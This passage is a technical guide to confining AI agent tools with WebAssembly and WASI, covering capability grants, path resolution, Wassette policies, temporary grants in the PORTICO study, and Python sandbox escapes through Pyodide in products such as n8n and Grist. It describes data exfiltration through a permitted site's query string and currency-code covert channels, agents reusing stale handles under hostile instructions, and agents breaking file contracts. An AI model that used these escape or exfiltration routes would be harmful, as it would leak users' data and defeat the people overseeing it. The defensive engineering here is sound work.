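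An operator should therefore list every way the model can trigger an action, including built-in functions, shell commands, MCP servers and tools that install other tools. Each one needs its own boundary. If there is no time to rewrite a local MCP server as a component, it can run in gVisor or a microVM. For a remote server, the operator can control only what the agent sends and which of the server's tools it may call.

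## Granting access to files and the network through WASI

A component's imports show that it can request files and web pages, but not which ones. The host sets those limits when it creates an instance. For the invoice tool, the host grants one folder as a capability and puts one site on an access list, which it checks whenever the tool requests an address. Components can pass on part of a capability, but an access list is easier for a user to read and change.

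### Capabilities and access lists

In 1966, researchers at MIT described capabilities for computers that ran many people's programs at once. Each computation had a numbered list of capabilities. Each entry pointed to an object, such as a block of stored data, and recorded whether the computation could read, write or execute it. A program used an object by giving the number of its entry, and a number without an entry caused an error.

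The same design let a program start another one with less power, and a program could not pass on any permission it did not have itself. A debugger, for example, could let a faulty program run a piece of code but not read it, and could take the permission away later.

Most operating systems use access control lists instead. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) compares them with capabilities using a table that has a row for each program or user and a column for each resource. An access control list is a column, such as a file's list of the users who can open it, and a capability list is a row. Many people concluded that the two were equivalent, since both record the same table.

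Miller and colleagues reply that the table omits how permissions change and how a program refers to a resource. Under an access control list, the program gives a name, such as a path, and the system separately looks up whether the user has permission. The program never chooses which permission to use. A capability both identifies a resource and grants permission to use it, so a program cannot name a resource that it has no right to use.

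In the object-capability model, a resource can be a program. A component can pass a reference to another component only if it already holds that reference and a reference to the recipient. A group of components with no outside references therefore cannot get one from each other. This answers an old objection that capabilities spread without control. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro trace that objection to analyses that considered only how access rights were arranged.

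Miller's thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), addresses the broader problem of how separately written programs can cooperate without damaging each other. The thesis distinguishes authority from privilege because privileges form chains, according to authority-delegation-garden-patch's summary, *Miller (2006) Robust Composition*. For example, the invoice tool has no permission to send email, but if the agent emails whatever the tool returns, the tool can in effect send email through the agent.

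### Five tests for a grant

These texts suggest five tests for any grant that a host makes.

| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| Reference required | Must the program present a reference each time it uses the resource? |
| Unforgeable | Is it impossible to make a working reference by guessing or copying data? |
| Name and permission joined | Does naming the resource always carry the right to use it? |
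| Narrowing | Can the holder pass on a weaker version? |
| Revocation | Can the giver end the access later? |

Access can be revoked even though nobody can reach into a program and remove a reference it holds. Miller and colleagues describe a solution from 1974 in which the giver creates a small forwarder, hands over a reference to the forwarder and keeps a switch that turns it off. The forwarder passes requests to the real resource until the giver switches it off. Switching it off also cuts off anyone to whom the recipient has passed the reference. A forwarder can also narrow a grant by passing on only read requests.

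Unix file descriptors are close to this model. A file descriptor is a number that stands for an open file, and a process can send one to another process. Miller and colleagues call descriptors nearly equivalent to object capabilities. The main difference is that an access control list governs the channel over which processes send them. WASI's preopens are descriptors for directories.

### How WASI opens a file

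Every WASI function that uses a path takes a directory handle and a path relative to that directory, according to *WASI filesystem path resolution*. Absolute paths fail. A program in C or Rust can still call `open("/invoices/2026-11/acme.pdf")`, because the WASI library inside the guest keeps a list of preopen names and their handles, as Voigt explains. The library finds the preopen named `/invoices` and calls the host to open `2026-11/acme.pdf` below it.

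The host cannot simply pass this request to the operating system. The usual Unix function, `openat`, also accepts a base directory, but it readily follows a path out of that directory. A host can prevent this by opening one part of the path at a time and telling the system not to follow symbolic links, which are folder entries that point to another path. It handles each part as follows:

- For an ordinary name, it opens the file or folder below the current one.
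- For `..`, it goes back one folder, or refuses if it is already at the base.
- For a symbolic link, it reads the link's target and puts the parts of that target at the front of the remaining path. It refuses an absolute target.

If `latest` is a link to `2026-11`, the path `latest/acme.pdf` becomes `2026-11/acme.pdf` and opens normally. If someone changes the link to `../.ssh`, the next part of the path is `..`, and the host refuses to follow it because it is still at the base folder. Recent versions of Linux can resolve a path this way in a single system call. Either way, the code that resolves paths is part of the trusted computing base, and a mistake in it can expose files outside the folder.

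A path may not leave the folder, even briefly. Otherwise the guest could try `../taxes/../invoices/acme.pdf` and learn from the result whether a folder called `taxes` exists. The host also checks a link when the guest uses it, not when someone creates it, because other programs can add or rename links in the same folder at any time.

Google's Fuchsia operating system removes `..` from file system requests, so a program must work out the final path before sending one. Fuchsia's *Dot Dot Considered Harmful* argues that file access without `..` fits naturally into a capability system. WASI accepts `..`, which helps existing programs but leaves more checking to the host.

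These rules can surprise users. In a report in Bytecode Alliance's *Stream* (2023), a user gave a program access to the entire disk, but a link to `/tmp/bar` still failed. A maintainer suspected that the ban on absolute links was the cause and suggested a relative link. If some of the invoices are links to another drive, the user has to copy the linked files into the folder or grant access to the folder on that drive separately.

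Overlapping preopens can also make the same path lead to different files. *WASI preopen ambiguity in POSIX-like runtimes can break path equivalence* describes a program with one preopen named `/` and another named `/lib`. Opening `/lib/marker.txt` directly returned the file in the second preopen, but opening `/` and then `lib/marker.txt` below it returned a different file inside the first. The results differed because the guest's library chose a preopen by matching names in the first case, while the host followed a directory handle in the second. Preopen names that do not overlap are safer.

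Path checks do not catch hard links, which are additional names for the same file. A hard link in the invoice folder to a file elsewhere looks like any other file and opens normally. The user should therefore grant a folder where untrusted programs cannot create files.

The host can make a preopen read-only, and Wasmtime applies this setting to everything the guest opens below it. The guest cannot create, change or delete anything there, or alter file timestamps. It also cannot create a hard link in a writable folder to a file in a read-only one, which would let it edit the original file through the link.

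### Owned and borrowed handles

When a component requests its preopens, Wasmtime stores the open directories in a table and gives the component only numbers that refer to them. This closely resembles the numbered capability lists described in 1966. If the component uses a number without an entry, or passes the number of an HTTP response where the host expects a directory, the call traps. Each component has its own numbers, so a 3 in the PDF parser is unrelated to a 3 in the main component.

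Components can also pass handles to each other, and WIT distinguishes two ways of doing so. An owned handle moves to the receiver, and the sender loses it. A borrowed handle is a loan for the length of one call. If the receiver has not given it up when the call returns, the runtime stops it with a trap. The parser's function could look like this:

```wit
parse: func(invoice: borrow<descriptor>) -> result<amount, string>;
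```

A `descriptor` is WASI's type for an open file or directory. The main component opens `acme.pdf` for reading and lends the handle to the parser, which needs no preopens of its own. The parser can read that file but cannot open others, because a file handle gives access only to its own file. The parser loses this access when the call ends. It would have even less access if the main component copied the file's bytes to it instead of lending the handle.

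According to Hayes and Wuyts, streams in WASI 0.3 behave like owned handles, except that components cannot borrow them. A stream gives less access than a file handle. A parser that is given a stream receives the bytes once and in order, and it cannot go back, read the file's date or write anything. Whoever supplies the bytes keeps the other end and can stop sending at any point. A component that wants to inspect the data before passing it on has to read the stream and write a new one.

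### Granting one folder and one site

A developer who embeds Wasmtime can grant the folder in two lines of Rust:

```rust
let mut wasi = WasiCtxBuilder::new();
wasi.preopened_dir("/home/ana/invoices", "/invoices", FsPerms::ReadOnly)?;
```

The first path is the real folder, and the second is the name the guest sees. Older versions of Wasmtime take separate permissions for files and directories. By default, the guest can use clocks and random numbers, but it gets no environment variables, arguments or other folders. It can also create network sockets by default, but Wasmtime blocks every address and every domain name lookup.

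These lines do not limit HTTP requests, which Wasmtime handles separately. The developer has to add code that checks the destination of each request. In Wassette, the user can set both limits in a policy file, which lists the names that a component may use:

```yaml
version: "1.0"
description: "Invoice tool"
permissions:
  storage:
    allow:
    - uri: "fs:///home/ana/invoices/**"
      access: ["read"]
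  network:
    allow:
    - host: "rates.example.com"
```

Wassette also has commands that make the same changes. For example, `wassette permission grant network invoice-tool rates.example.com` adds the site.

### Four attempts to get around the limits

Suppose an attacker uses a malicious invoice to exploit a bug in the tool's PDF library and takes control of the whole component. The attacker then has all the access the host granted the component and can look for ways around the limits on that access from inside.

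If the attacker requests `/invoices/../.ssh/id_ed25519`, the host refuses because the path leaves the base folder. The full path `/home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519` also fails because no preopen has a matching name. In *One day, one feature*, k33g (2026) tried a similar request with Mini Me, a small agent that runs its tools in wazero. Its note-reading tool could access only the `notes` folder. When the user asked for a note named `../agent.yaml`, the tool could not open it, although the file existed.

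That example also shows that a host can set read and write access to folders separately for each tool. One tool counted words and had no folder access, two could only read `notes`, and a fourth could only write to `out`. The author had turned off the agent's shell and editing tools, so the model had no other way to reach the file.

The user's shell has an API key in an environment variable. The attacker asks WASI for the environment and receives an empty list, because the host has passed no variables to the sandbox. If the exchange-rate site requires the key, the host should add it to the request after the request leaves the sandbox, as Willison's proxy does.

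The attacker tries to send an invoice to another site, `collector.example`. The host checks this name against its list and refuses the request. The tool does not import raw sockets, so it cannot connect another way.

**Data sent to the permitted site.** The attacker requests this address, with the text of an invoice at the end:

`https://rates.example.com/latest?currency=USD&note=...`

This attempt succeeds because the site's name is on the list and the host does not examine the rest of the request. Anyone who can read the site's logs can read the invoice. The risk is greater if anyone can open an account on the permitted site, as with cloud storage, because the attacker can have the data sent to their own account.

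Refusing the extra text would help, but even a plain currency code can carry information. If the site offers 128 currencies, each request can convey 7 bits, so eight requests can convey 56 bits, enough for a 16-digit card number, which needs about 53. The host can close this channel by fetching all the rates itself and passing them in.

### Which grants are capabilities

| Grant | Reference required | Unforgeable | Name and permission joined | Narrowing | Revocation | Type |
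|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preopened folder | Yes | Yes | Yes | To a subfolder or one file | By ending the instance | Capability |
| Borrowed handle | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the resource | When the call returns | Capability |
| Key in an environment variable | No | No | No | Only by the service that issued it | Only by that service | Copied data |
| Sockets in WASI 0.2 | Yes, a network handle | Yes | No | No | By changing the host's rule | Access list behind a handle |
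| Sockets in WASI 0.3 | No | No reference exists | No | No | By changing the host's rule | Access list |
| Wassette's policy file | No | No reference exists | No | Only by the user | By command | Access list |

Preopens and borrowed handles are full capabilities only at the component's boundary. Inside the component, any library can list the preopens and use all of them. The guest's library also lets ordinary code refer to files by path and finds the handle automatically. Code that opens a path from an untrusted source can therefore still become a confused deputy, tricked into using its own access for someone else.

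Named imports reduce this problem. Wasmtime lets a component import the file interface more than once under different names, and the host can give each import access to different folders. The invoice tool could have an import called `invoices` for reading and another called `reports` for writing. A reviewer would then see the purpose of each grant in the component itself.

A component can narrow a preopen by opening the subfolder `2026-11` and passing on only that handle. The receiver then cannot use `..` to reach the other months. However, if the preopen is writable, the component probably cannot make the subfolder handle read-only, because Wasmtime checks the permission that the subfolder inherited from the preopen, not the mode in which the component opened it. The component can still pass on a read-only handle to a single file.

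Wasmtime stores environment variables as plain text, which any code in the component can read without presenting a reference. If a variable contains an API key, the text works as a capability at the service that issued it, but a program can copy it into a file, a web request or the tool's answer. Miller and colleagues trace a well-known 1984 argument against capabilities to this confusion of capabilities with data. The argument showed that a secret could leak when a program wrote a capability into shared memory as ordinary data. The attack fails in systems that keep the two apart. Copying a WASI handle into a web request doesn't leak access, because the component sees the handle only as a number, such as 3, that is of no use to anyone else.

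In WASI 0.2, a program supplies a network handle and, separately, the address to connect to. The handle stands for the network in general, and the host checks the address against its own rule. In practice this is an access list, even though the handle looks like a capability. WASI 0.3 removes the handle, which makes the access list easier to recognize from the interface. In both versions, an open connection is a capability, so a component can connect to a database and pass the connection to another component that has no network access of its own.

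Wassette's policy file is an access list that, unusually, groups permissions by component instead of by resource. This makes it a row in the table that Miller and colleagues describe, but the row holds names, not references, and the component cannot pass part of it to another component. Wassette has to turn the storage entries into preopens before the tool can use them, because WASI programs can only reach files through preopens. Microsoft's example policy also lists a single file, `config/app.yaml`. A preopen is a directory, so users should test that such an entry does not expose the rest of the folder.

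The policy file is probably the most useful of these grants for someone approving tools. It is short, readable and easy to change, and `wassette policy get` prints it for any component. But the agent must not be able to edit it. An agent with an ordinary shell could run `wassette permission grant` itself.

### Narrowing a grant with another component

An HTTP access list covers whole sites, but the invoice tool needs only one kind of request. A component between the tool and the network can enforce that stricter limit. WASI 0.3 supports this with the `middleware` world in `wasi:http`. A component built for this world exports `handler`, the interface that receives a request and returns a response, and imports a `handler` that it can forward requests to.

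Three components then form a chain. The invoice tool imports `handler` instead of `client`, so it cannot contact a site directly. Its requests go to a filter, and the filter's requests go to a small sender, the only component that imports `client`. Hayes and Wuyts' `middleware` world includes `client` as well, which the filter does not need. A developer can write a narrower world for it:

```wit
world rate-filter {
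    import wasi:http/handler@0.3.0;
    export wasi:http/handler@0.3.0;
}
```

The filter reads the currency code from the tool's request and checks it against a list. It builds a new request with only that code, so extra text, headers and attachments never reach the sender. It can also limit the number of requests per day, which makes leaking data through the choice of currency much slower. The host should still restrict the sender to the exchange-rate site in case the filter has a bug.

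The filter can also act as the forwarder that Miller and colleagues describe. For this, it needs one more function, which only the host can call, that stops all forwarding. Once the host calls it, the invoice tool keeps its import, but every request returns an error. This works only while the same instance of the filter keeps running. Wassette creates a new instance for each call, so its users should revoke access through the policy instead.

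The same method works for files. A component could export WASI's file interface and show the tool only PDF files, or a read-only version of a writable folder. This takes more work because the component has to handle all of the file interface's many functions correctly. In WASI 0.2, the sandwich problem makes the HTTP version hard to build too, so the HTTP filter belongs in the host's code.

### Taking access back during a task

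Most hosts grant access for a whole session, although an agent may need a file for only a few minutes. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies what happens to access that a coding agent no longer needs. It uses PORTICO, a program that sits between the model and its tools. PORTICO does not use WebAssembly, but its handles work much like WASI's.

A person first writes a contract for the task, listing the files the agent can use from the start, those it can request later, those it can never use, and the events that end a temporary grant. In one example, the agent must add a timeout setting to `src/api.py` and carry the change into `src/serialization.py`. It starts with access to the API file and its tests. When it requests the serialization file, PORTICO checks the contract and issues a handle that is valid only for that stage of the work. Once the tests pass, PORTICO removes the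 handle from the model's list of options and rejects any later attempt to use it.

PORTICO extends or ends a grant only in response to events from trusted sources, such as a test that it started itself or a person's approval. Model output stating that a task needs more time or is finished does not change the grant. If several requests can run at once, PORTICO also has to check a handle immediately before each action. Otherwise an action it had already approved could still take effect after the grant ended.

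Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that made the same grants at the same time but never withdrew them. Both completed all ten test runs. When the agent then tried to read the temporary file again, PORTICO refused every time, while the other version always allowed it. In six further cases, a model received hostile instructions to reuse an old handle to write a file, change a Git repository or send data. PORTICO blocked all six attempts, and the other version allowed them.

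These results show that the mechanism works, but they follow almost directly from its design, since the two versions differed only in whether they withdrew access. They do not measure how often agents misuse old permissions in ordinary work. The results on how PORTICO affects task success are more informative. On 37 tasks that often needed extra files, the agent succeeded in 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO and in 180 with a fixed list of permissions. Without any temporary grants, the success rate fell to 21%. In another set of 42 runs on real projects, the agent succeeded in 31 with PORTICO and in all 42 when grants lasted for the whole task. Some contracts ended a grant too early or gave the agent no way to renew it.

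In tasks with tempting but forbidden files, an agent with full access broke the contract in every run, one with a fixed list did so in 82% of runs, and one with PORTICO did so in none. But the same contract set PORTICO's limits and defined the violations, so this result depends on someone writing a good contract. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long that takes.

Temporary grants are worth the trouble for access that can do serious damage, such as writing to a repository or publishing a package. They add little for the invoice tool's read-only folder. Wassette starts each call with the current permissions, so users can revoke access before the next call by running `wassette permission revoke`. A component that keeps running is harder to restrict because it may still hold open files and connections. The host has to put a forwarder in front of them or end the instance.

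### Using grants as audit records

A log of what an agent did is often hard to interpret. An entry for a shell command contains the text of the command, but not the files that the command and its child processes could reach. One experimental coding agent avoids this problem by having no shell. The model writes a program in Rust, compiles it to WebAssembly and runs it with a tool whose arguments include the folders to preopen. If it ran the invoice program this way, the log entry would look like this:

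```json
{"name": "wasmtime_exec",
 "arguments": {"path": "invoice.wasm", "dirs": "invoices::/invoices"}}
```

The program can reach only the folders that the model names in the `dirs` argument, and the log records that argument. A reviewer can therefore identify everything the run could have changed without reading the Rust code, and a supervising program can reject any call that requests a folder outside the project.

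This design needs the supervising program because the model chooses its own permissions. Without it, a model that follows a hostile instruction could request the user's whole home folder, and the log would record the request without preventing it. The log entry shows only what the sandboxed program could have changed, not what it did change. In this example, it does not show whether the program needed to write to the folder or only to read it.

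The agent's other tools, which edit files and download Rust packages, run outside WebAssembly, so a reviewer has to read their log entries too. The log must be stored outside every preopened folder, in a place those tools can't access. PORTICO keeps more detailed records, logging each request, grant, refusal and withdrawal with the reason for it. A host that uses Wassette should keep a similar history, because the policy file contains only the current permissions, and after an incident the user needs to know which permissions the tool had at the time.

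## Running Python and other model-written scripts

Limits on which folders and sites code can reach protect the user only if the code has no other way out of the sandbox, and Python scripts have often had one. They need a whole interpreter inside the sandbox, and the best-known WebAssembly build of Python works closely with a JavaScript program on the host. Between autumn 2025 and August 2026, researchers reported that scripts could escape through this connection in at least eight products.

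### Why Python needs a whole interpreter

A Rust compiler can turn a program into WebAssembly ahead of time, which is much harder to do for Python. *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM* (Willison, 2026) explains that a Python program can build new code as text and run it with `eval()`, so it needs a full interpreter while it runs. JavaScript needs an interpreter for the same reason.

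CPython, the standard Python interpreter, is a C program that developers compile to WebAssembly once. The host loads the same module for every script and copies the script into linear memory as text. When the script adds two invoice amounts, the interpreter reads that line and does the addition with its own WebAssembly instructions.

The module's imports are therefore the interpreter's, whichever script it runs. A script that sorts a list of names and one that reads every invoice have identical imports, so a reviewer can't learn anything about either script from them. The host has to choose which folders and sites each run can access.

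WebAssembly also cannot enforce rules between a script and its interpreter, such as a ban on importing certain Python modules, because both run as one program in one memory. A script that gets around the ban can call any host function that the interpreter can call.

### Four ways to run Python

**Pyodide** is CPython compiled to WebAssembly with Emscripten, a toolchain that also generates JavaScript to emulate operating system functions. It runs in browsers and in Node.js and Deno, which run JavaScript on servers and desktops. The files a script uses are normally JavaScript objects in memory.

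Pyodide has the best package support of the four. According to *Publishing WASM wheels to PyPI for use with Pyodide* (Willison, 2026), its maintainers used to build and host more than 300 packages and review each new one by hand. Since version 314.0, package developers have been able to publish their own Pyodide builds on PyPI, Python's public package registry, under the PEP 783 standard. Each build works only with matching Pyodide versions. Pyodide 314 runs Python 3.14, while versions 0.28 and 0.29 run Python 3.13, according to Pydantic, a company that makes Python tools. Publishing directly to PyPI also ends the manual review, so a script that installs packages as it runs may load code that nobody has checked.

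**Standard Python for WASI** runs in Wasmtime or another WASI runtime without JavaScript, and a script can reach files only through preopens. In an early demonstration, Python 3.6 ran in Wasmer with access to a single directory (Willison, *Python Sandbox in Web Assembly*). Pure-Python packages usually work if the host puts them in a folder the interpreter can read. Packages with C code are harder to use because Python had no platform tag for WASI in March 2026 and Pyodide's builds depend on Emscripten's JavaScript.

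**componentize-py** combines a Python program, its packages and CPython in one component. The developer chooses the WIT world. To run scripts that a model writes later, the program can export a single function:

```wit
world script-runner {
    export run: func(code: string) -> result<string, string>;
}
```

The program passes the text to Python's `exec()` function and returns whatever the script printed. The script can import only the packages that the developer included. The finished component still lists some WASI imports because CPython needs them. While building the component, componentize-py does much of the interpreter's start-up work and stores the result, so each new instance has less to do.

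**MicroPython** is a separate, much smaller implementation of Python 3 for microcontrollers. It includes only a small part of the standard library and cannot load CPython's compiled packages, so a script that imports pandas will fail. Willison's build runs in Wasmtime.

| Route | Host | Packages | Size | Start-up | State between calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyodide | Browser, Node.js or Deno | Pure Python and many with C code | Several megabytes, plus packages | Slow, especially with large packages | Kept while the interpreter stays loaded |
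| Standard Python for WASI | WASI runtime | Mostly pure Python | Tens of megabytes with the standard library | Interpreter starts afresh for each script | Lost when the script ends |
| componentize-py | Component runtime | Those chosen at build time | Tens of megabytes per component | Shorter, after work done at build time | Kept while the instance exists |
| MicroPython | Wasmtime | Very few | 362 KB | Probably the shortest | Kept in Willison's design |

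Pyodide's *Frequently Asked Questions* shows how a host can give each script its own dictionary of variables. This keeps the scripts' variables separate, but the scripts still share loaded modules. If one script replaces a function in Python's `json` module, the next script gets the replacement.

For scripts that run on a server, componentize-py is probably the best default because the host needs no JavaScript and the developer can withhold files and network access in the usual way. Pyodide is the practical choice for scripts that need scientific packages, as long as something other than Pyodide confines them. Scripts in other languages can also run in WebAssembly. Willison has run Luau, a small language from the games company Roblox, this way, and JavaScript can run in QuickJS, a compact engine with a WebAssembly build.

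### Keeping variables between calls

A model that analyses invoices often works in several steps. It loads the amounts, looks at them, and then writes more code to group them by supplier. If the variables disappear after each step, every new script has to load the invoices again.

Willison faced this problem with Datasette Agent, an assistant for his database software Datasette. Datasette plugins run with the application's full privileges, so a faulty or malicious one can break the application or leak private data. He wanted a safe way to run plugin-like code, such as a scheduled script that fetches data from an approved site and turns it into database rows. In June 2026 he released `micropython-wasm`, an early test version of a Python package for this purpose.

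| Willison's requirement | What the design provides |
|---|---|
| Installation from PyPI without extra steps | The package includes the compiled interpreter, and Wasmtime's Python library comes ready-built |
| Memory and processor limits | Wasmtime enforces both, though Willison is unsure where to set the processor limit |
| Control over files | The host has to grant each folder |
| Control over the network | Scripts get no connection except through the host |
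| Functions that scripts can call on the host | 78 lines of C connect them to MicroPython |
| Robust, supported and documented software | Not yet |

The compiled interpreter has one entry point, which starts MicroPython, runs some code and stops. Calling it once for each script would lose the variables. Willison's solution is to call it once and never let it finish until the session ends. A session looks like this:

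```python
from micropython_wasm import MicroPythonSession

with MicroPythonSession() as session:
    session.run("amounts = [1200, 850]")
    print(session.run("print(sum(amounts))").stdout)
```

The second call prints 2050, because `amounts` still exists. It works as follows:

1. The host starts the guest in a separate thread. Inside the guest, MicroPython runs a short loop that calls a host function named `__session_next__`.
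2. The host function does not return until there is code to run. A WebAssembly guest cannot continue while it waits for a host function, so the interpreter stops there with its memory intact.
3. When the application calls `session.run`, the host puts the code in a queue. The host function takes it out and returns it to the guest.
4. MicroPython runs the code with `eval()` and reports the outcome through a second host function, `__session_result__`. The loop then calls `__session_next__` again.

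This method doesn't require changing WebAssembly or saving the interpreter's memory. But it uses a thread and some memory for every open session, even while the model generates its next action. If a script exceeds its processor limit and Wasmtime stops the guest, the session loses its variables.

In a persistent session, one script can also corrupt the results of later ones. Suppose a malicious invoice leads the model to write code that redefines `sum`. Every later total in that session may be wrong, even if the script that computes it is correct. The scripts also share an interpreter with the loop that reports their results, so a hostile script could probably forge those results. A host should give each user and task a separate session, and start a new one after the agent handles untrusted data.

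Willison acknowledges doubts about the software. A coding agent wrote most of it, including the C, and he does not consider himself a C programmer. He read the code, had two models explain it and tested it heavily. He also had GPT-5.5 try to break out of the sandbox through the Datasette Agent plugin, and it had not succeeded by the time he wrote. That is weak evidence that the sandbox is secure, since the April audit of Wasmtime stopped turning up new flaws while serious ones remained.

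His main argument is better. He reasons that because the C runs inside WebAssembly, a fatal mistake in it can at worst make the execution fail with an exception. This is nearly right, but Lehmann and colleagues showed that a memory error inside a guest can also falsify results or let an attacker misuse host functions. The attacker gains little if the only host function returns an exchange rate.

Willison uses the package himself but does not recommend it to anyone unwilling to take a significant risk. He hopes that companies with professional security teams will adopt the approach and publish their own versions. Until one does, developers can reasonably use his package for experiments and for data they could accept losing. They also need to update Wasmtime's Python library, because the package relies on it to confine the code it runs.

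### How scripts escaped through JavaScript

The worst failures involved Pyodide. n8n, a program for automating work between online services, used Pyodide on Node.js to run Python steps written by its users. According to Corgea's *n8n Vulnerable to Arbitrary Command Execution in Pyodide based Python Code Node*, any user who could create or edit a workflow could run commands on the host with n8n's privileges. Such a user could also get the passwords and access tokens that n8n stored for connected services. The flaw, CVE-2025-68668, has a severity of 9.9 out of 10.

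Grist, a spreadsheet program with Python formulas, let operators choose between several sandboxes, including Pyodide on Node.js. With Pyodide selected, opening a malicious document could start any program on the server (GCVE's *pyodide sandbox option is insecure* (2026)). A single formula was enough to exploit the flaw, CVE-2026-24002. Tokarev (2026), in *Cellbreak*, notes that governments and schools use Grist widely.

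The third case, Pydantic's `mcp-run-python`, already had a barrier that the other two lacked. This MCP server let agents run Python in Pyodide under Deno, which blocks access to files, the network and other programs unless the person who starts it grants permission. OSV's *GHSA-pfv4-wmph-5gc6* (2026) describes CVE-2026-25905, a flaw that still let scripts take over the JavaScript side of the server. An attacker could replace a tool that reads files with one that also sends them elsewhere, while the server appeared to work normally (OSV's *PYSEC 2026 2628*).

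A second flaw in the same server, CVE-2026-25904, was that its network permission covered the host machine, so scripts could contact databases and other local services that were closed to outside connections (OSV's *PYSEC 2026 2627*).

*Sandcastles, Not Sandboxes* (Tokarev and Pearl, August 2026) reported that seven products shared the weakness behind the n8n and Grist flaws. `mcp-run-python`, which the paper did not include, brings the total to eight.

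| Product | What it ran in Pyodide | JavaScript host | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| n8n | Workflow steps | Node.js | Moved Python to a separate runner |
| Grist | Spreadsheet formulas | Node.js | Moved Pyodide to Deno |
| Terrarium, from Cohere | Code from users and models | Node.js | Archived, flaw not fixed |
| smolagents, from Hugging Face | Code from agents, as an option | Deno | Removed the option |
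| langchain-sandbox | Code from agents | Deno | Archived |
| stlite | Data apps, including desktop ones | Node.js, as an option | No change |
| cibuildwheel | Tests of Python packages, as an experiment | Node.js | No change |
| mcp-run-python | Code from agents | Deno | Archived |

The seven products tried to confine scripts by blocking particular Python modules, such as those that start programs or give direct access to JavaScript. But all seven left `ctypes` available, a standard library module for calling compiled code. A script could use it to call functions that Emscripten provides for running JavaScript on the host. Blocking `ctypes` as well helps, but a script can often recover a blocked module by following the many references between Python objects.

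The scripts in these attacks stayed within linear memory, so they did not break WebAssembly. They called functions that the host had supplied, one of which could run any JavaScript. On Node.js, that JavaScript normally has all the privileges of the user who started the program. Importing that one function therefore gave the guest the host's entire ambient authority, and the effective boundary was a list of forbidden Python modules.

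The damage depended on what else the JavaScript process could reach. Tokarev and Pearl point out that cibuildwheel often runs in the same job that publishes a package. A malicious test could steal the publishing password or alter the package before release. An stlite desktop app runs Python in a restricted browser process by default, but a developer who needs access to the user's folders can move it to Node.js by changing a single setting. The maintainers of both projects consider whoever deploys the software responsible for isolation.

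This is fair for a library that clearly documents what it does not protect, but less fair to users of a product called a sandbox. Terrarium was built to run code from users and models, and in the configuration the researchers tested, anyone who could reach it could submit code without logging in.

### What Pyodide promises

Pyodide's maintainers do not seem to have published a security model for running untrusted code on a server. According to their *Frequently Asked Questions*, the browser prevents code from reading a user's local files. This fits a design in which the browser confines the code and Pyodide supplies only Python.

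Grist's developers already saw Pyodide this way before the attack. Their notes on the Pyodide option put "sandbox" in quotation marks and warned that Pyodide was not designed for sandboxing. In a forum discussion, *What is best suited as sandbox, between GVisor and Pyodide?*, a Grist developer called Pyodide's level of security a question mark and found the discussion among its own developers confusing. Operators who read only the setting's name would not have seen these warnings.

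In a notice reproduced in Glama's *MCP Run Python*, Pydantic's developers warn that Python code in Pyodide can run any JavaScript, and so can do whatever the JavaScript runtime can do. They describe both Pyodide and Deno as working as advertised. Developers should therefore treat Pyodide on a server as ordinary Python with the privileges of its host process.

Pyodide was written for the browser and is safer there. NVIDIA recommends running model-written Python in the user's browser instead of on the server. A script that escapes from Pyodide is then still in the browser's sandbox and cannot reach the company's servers directly. But it can reach whatever the surrounding web page can, including the user's account, so the page should run the script in a frame with restricted access.

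Such frames can fail too. Willison, in *58 posts tagged “sandboxing”*, describes an attack on ChatGPT that Parameter Labs reported in October 2026. ChatGPT showed custom web pages in restricted frames, but the main page accepted messages from those frames and inserted the messages' contents into itself. An attacker could use this to read another user's private data. OpenAI has fixed the flaw. The attack did not involve Python, but a page that runs Pyodide in a frame also has to check the messages it receives from that frame carefully.

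### Moving Pyodide to Deno

Grist fixed its flaw in version 1.7.9 by running Pyodide in Deno instead of Node.js. Willison had already tried a similar arrangement in *Running Python code in a Pyodide sandbox via Deno*. His Python program starts Deno as a separate process, sends it a script and reads back the result. If the script escapes from Pyodide, it reaches Deno's JavaScript, where Deno's permissions still apply.

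For a script that totals invoices, the command could look like this:

```sh
deno run --no-prompt --allow-read=./pyodide,./invoices runner.js
```

The first folder contains Pyodide's own files, and the second contains the invoices. The command gives no permission to write files, open network connections, read environment variables or start programs. The `--no-prompt` option makes Deno refuse such requests instead of asking the user.

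The protection is only as narrow as these permissions. Three of the products granted more than this:

- Grist's new version allowed access to environment variables, where many servers keep passwords and keys.
- smolagents allowed Deno to start other programs so that agents could use their tools. Code that escaped into Deno could start programs too.
- `mcp-run-python` needed access to the network and to one writable folder so that Pyodide could download and store packages (MagicSlides' *Python Sandbox* (2025)). Its developers allowed every network address, including the host's own.

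Each extra permission served a real feature, but the script could use it too. A host can avoid the last problem by downloading the packages in advance and running scripts without network access. It should also make the package folder read-only, or an escaped script could change the files that the next script loads.

Even narrow permissions may not cover everything. Tokarev and Pearl report that scripts in langchain-sandbox could run commands in a way that Deno's permission for starting programs did not control. According to Pydantic's notice, Deno also has no good way to limit memory, so a script could use up all of the machine's memory. A Deno process that handles code from strangers therefore needs to run inside a container or a microVM.

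Deno also has an uncertain future. On 9 October 2026, Willison reported that Cloudflare was buying the company behind it and would support the runtime for only one more year. Deno is open source, so others may continue the work. Node.js now has its own permission system, but it can only turn network access on or off, not limit it to particular hosts. A new product should not depend on Deno as its only barrier unless its developers have a plan for late 2027, when that support is due to end.

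### Moving Python out of the main program

n8n gave up WebAssembly for this task. From version 1.111.0 it offered a separate program, called a task runner, that runs ordinary Python, and version 2.0.0 made this the default. The main program sends each script to a runner and receives the result.

In internal mode, n8n starts the runner on its own machine and under its own user account, which n8n's *Set up task runners* calls "insecure by design". In external mode, the runner has its own container next to n8n, so a script that breaks out of the runner's Python restrictions can reach that container but not n8n's database or stored passwords.

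In January 2026, JFrog's *n8n Python runner sandbox escape* described a way around the new runner's restrictions that could lead to a full takeover of n8n in internal mode. GitLab's *n8n has a Python sandbox escape* followed in February, and NVD's *CVE-2026-27494 Detail* describes another escape. External mode limited the damage, but an escaped script might still interfere with other users' scripts in the same runner.

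These escapes show that the native runner's Python restrictions were no more reliable than the old ones in Pyodide, and that the added protection came from the container. Yet n8n still defaults to internal mode and only logs a warning, so many operators who updated to fix the Pyodide flaw may have gained much less protection than they expected.

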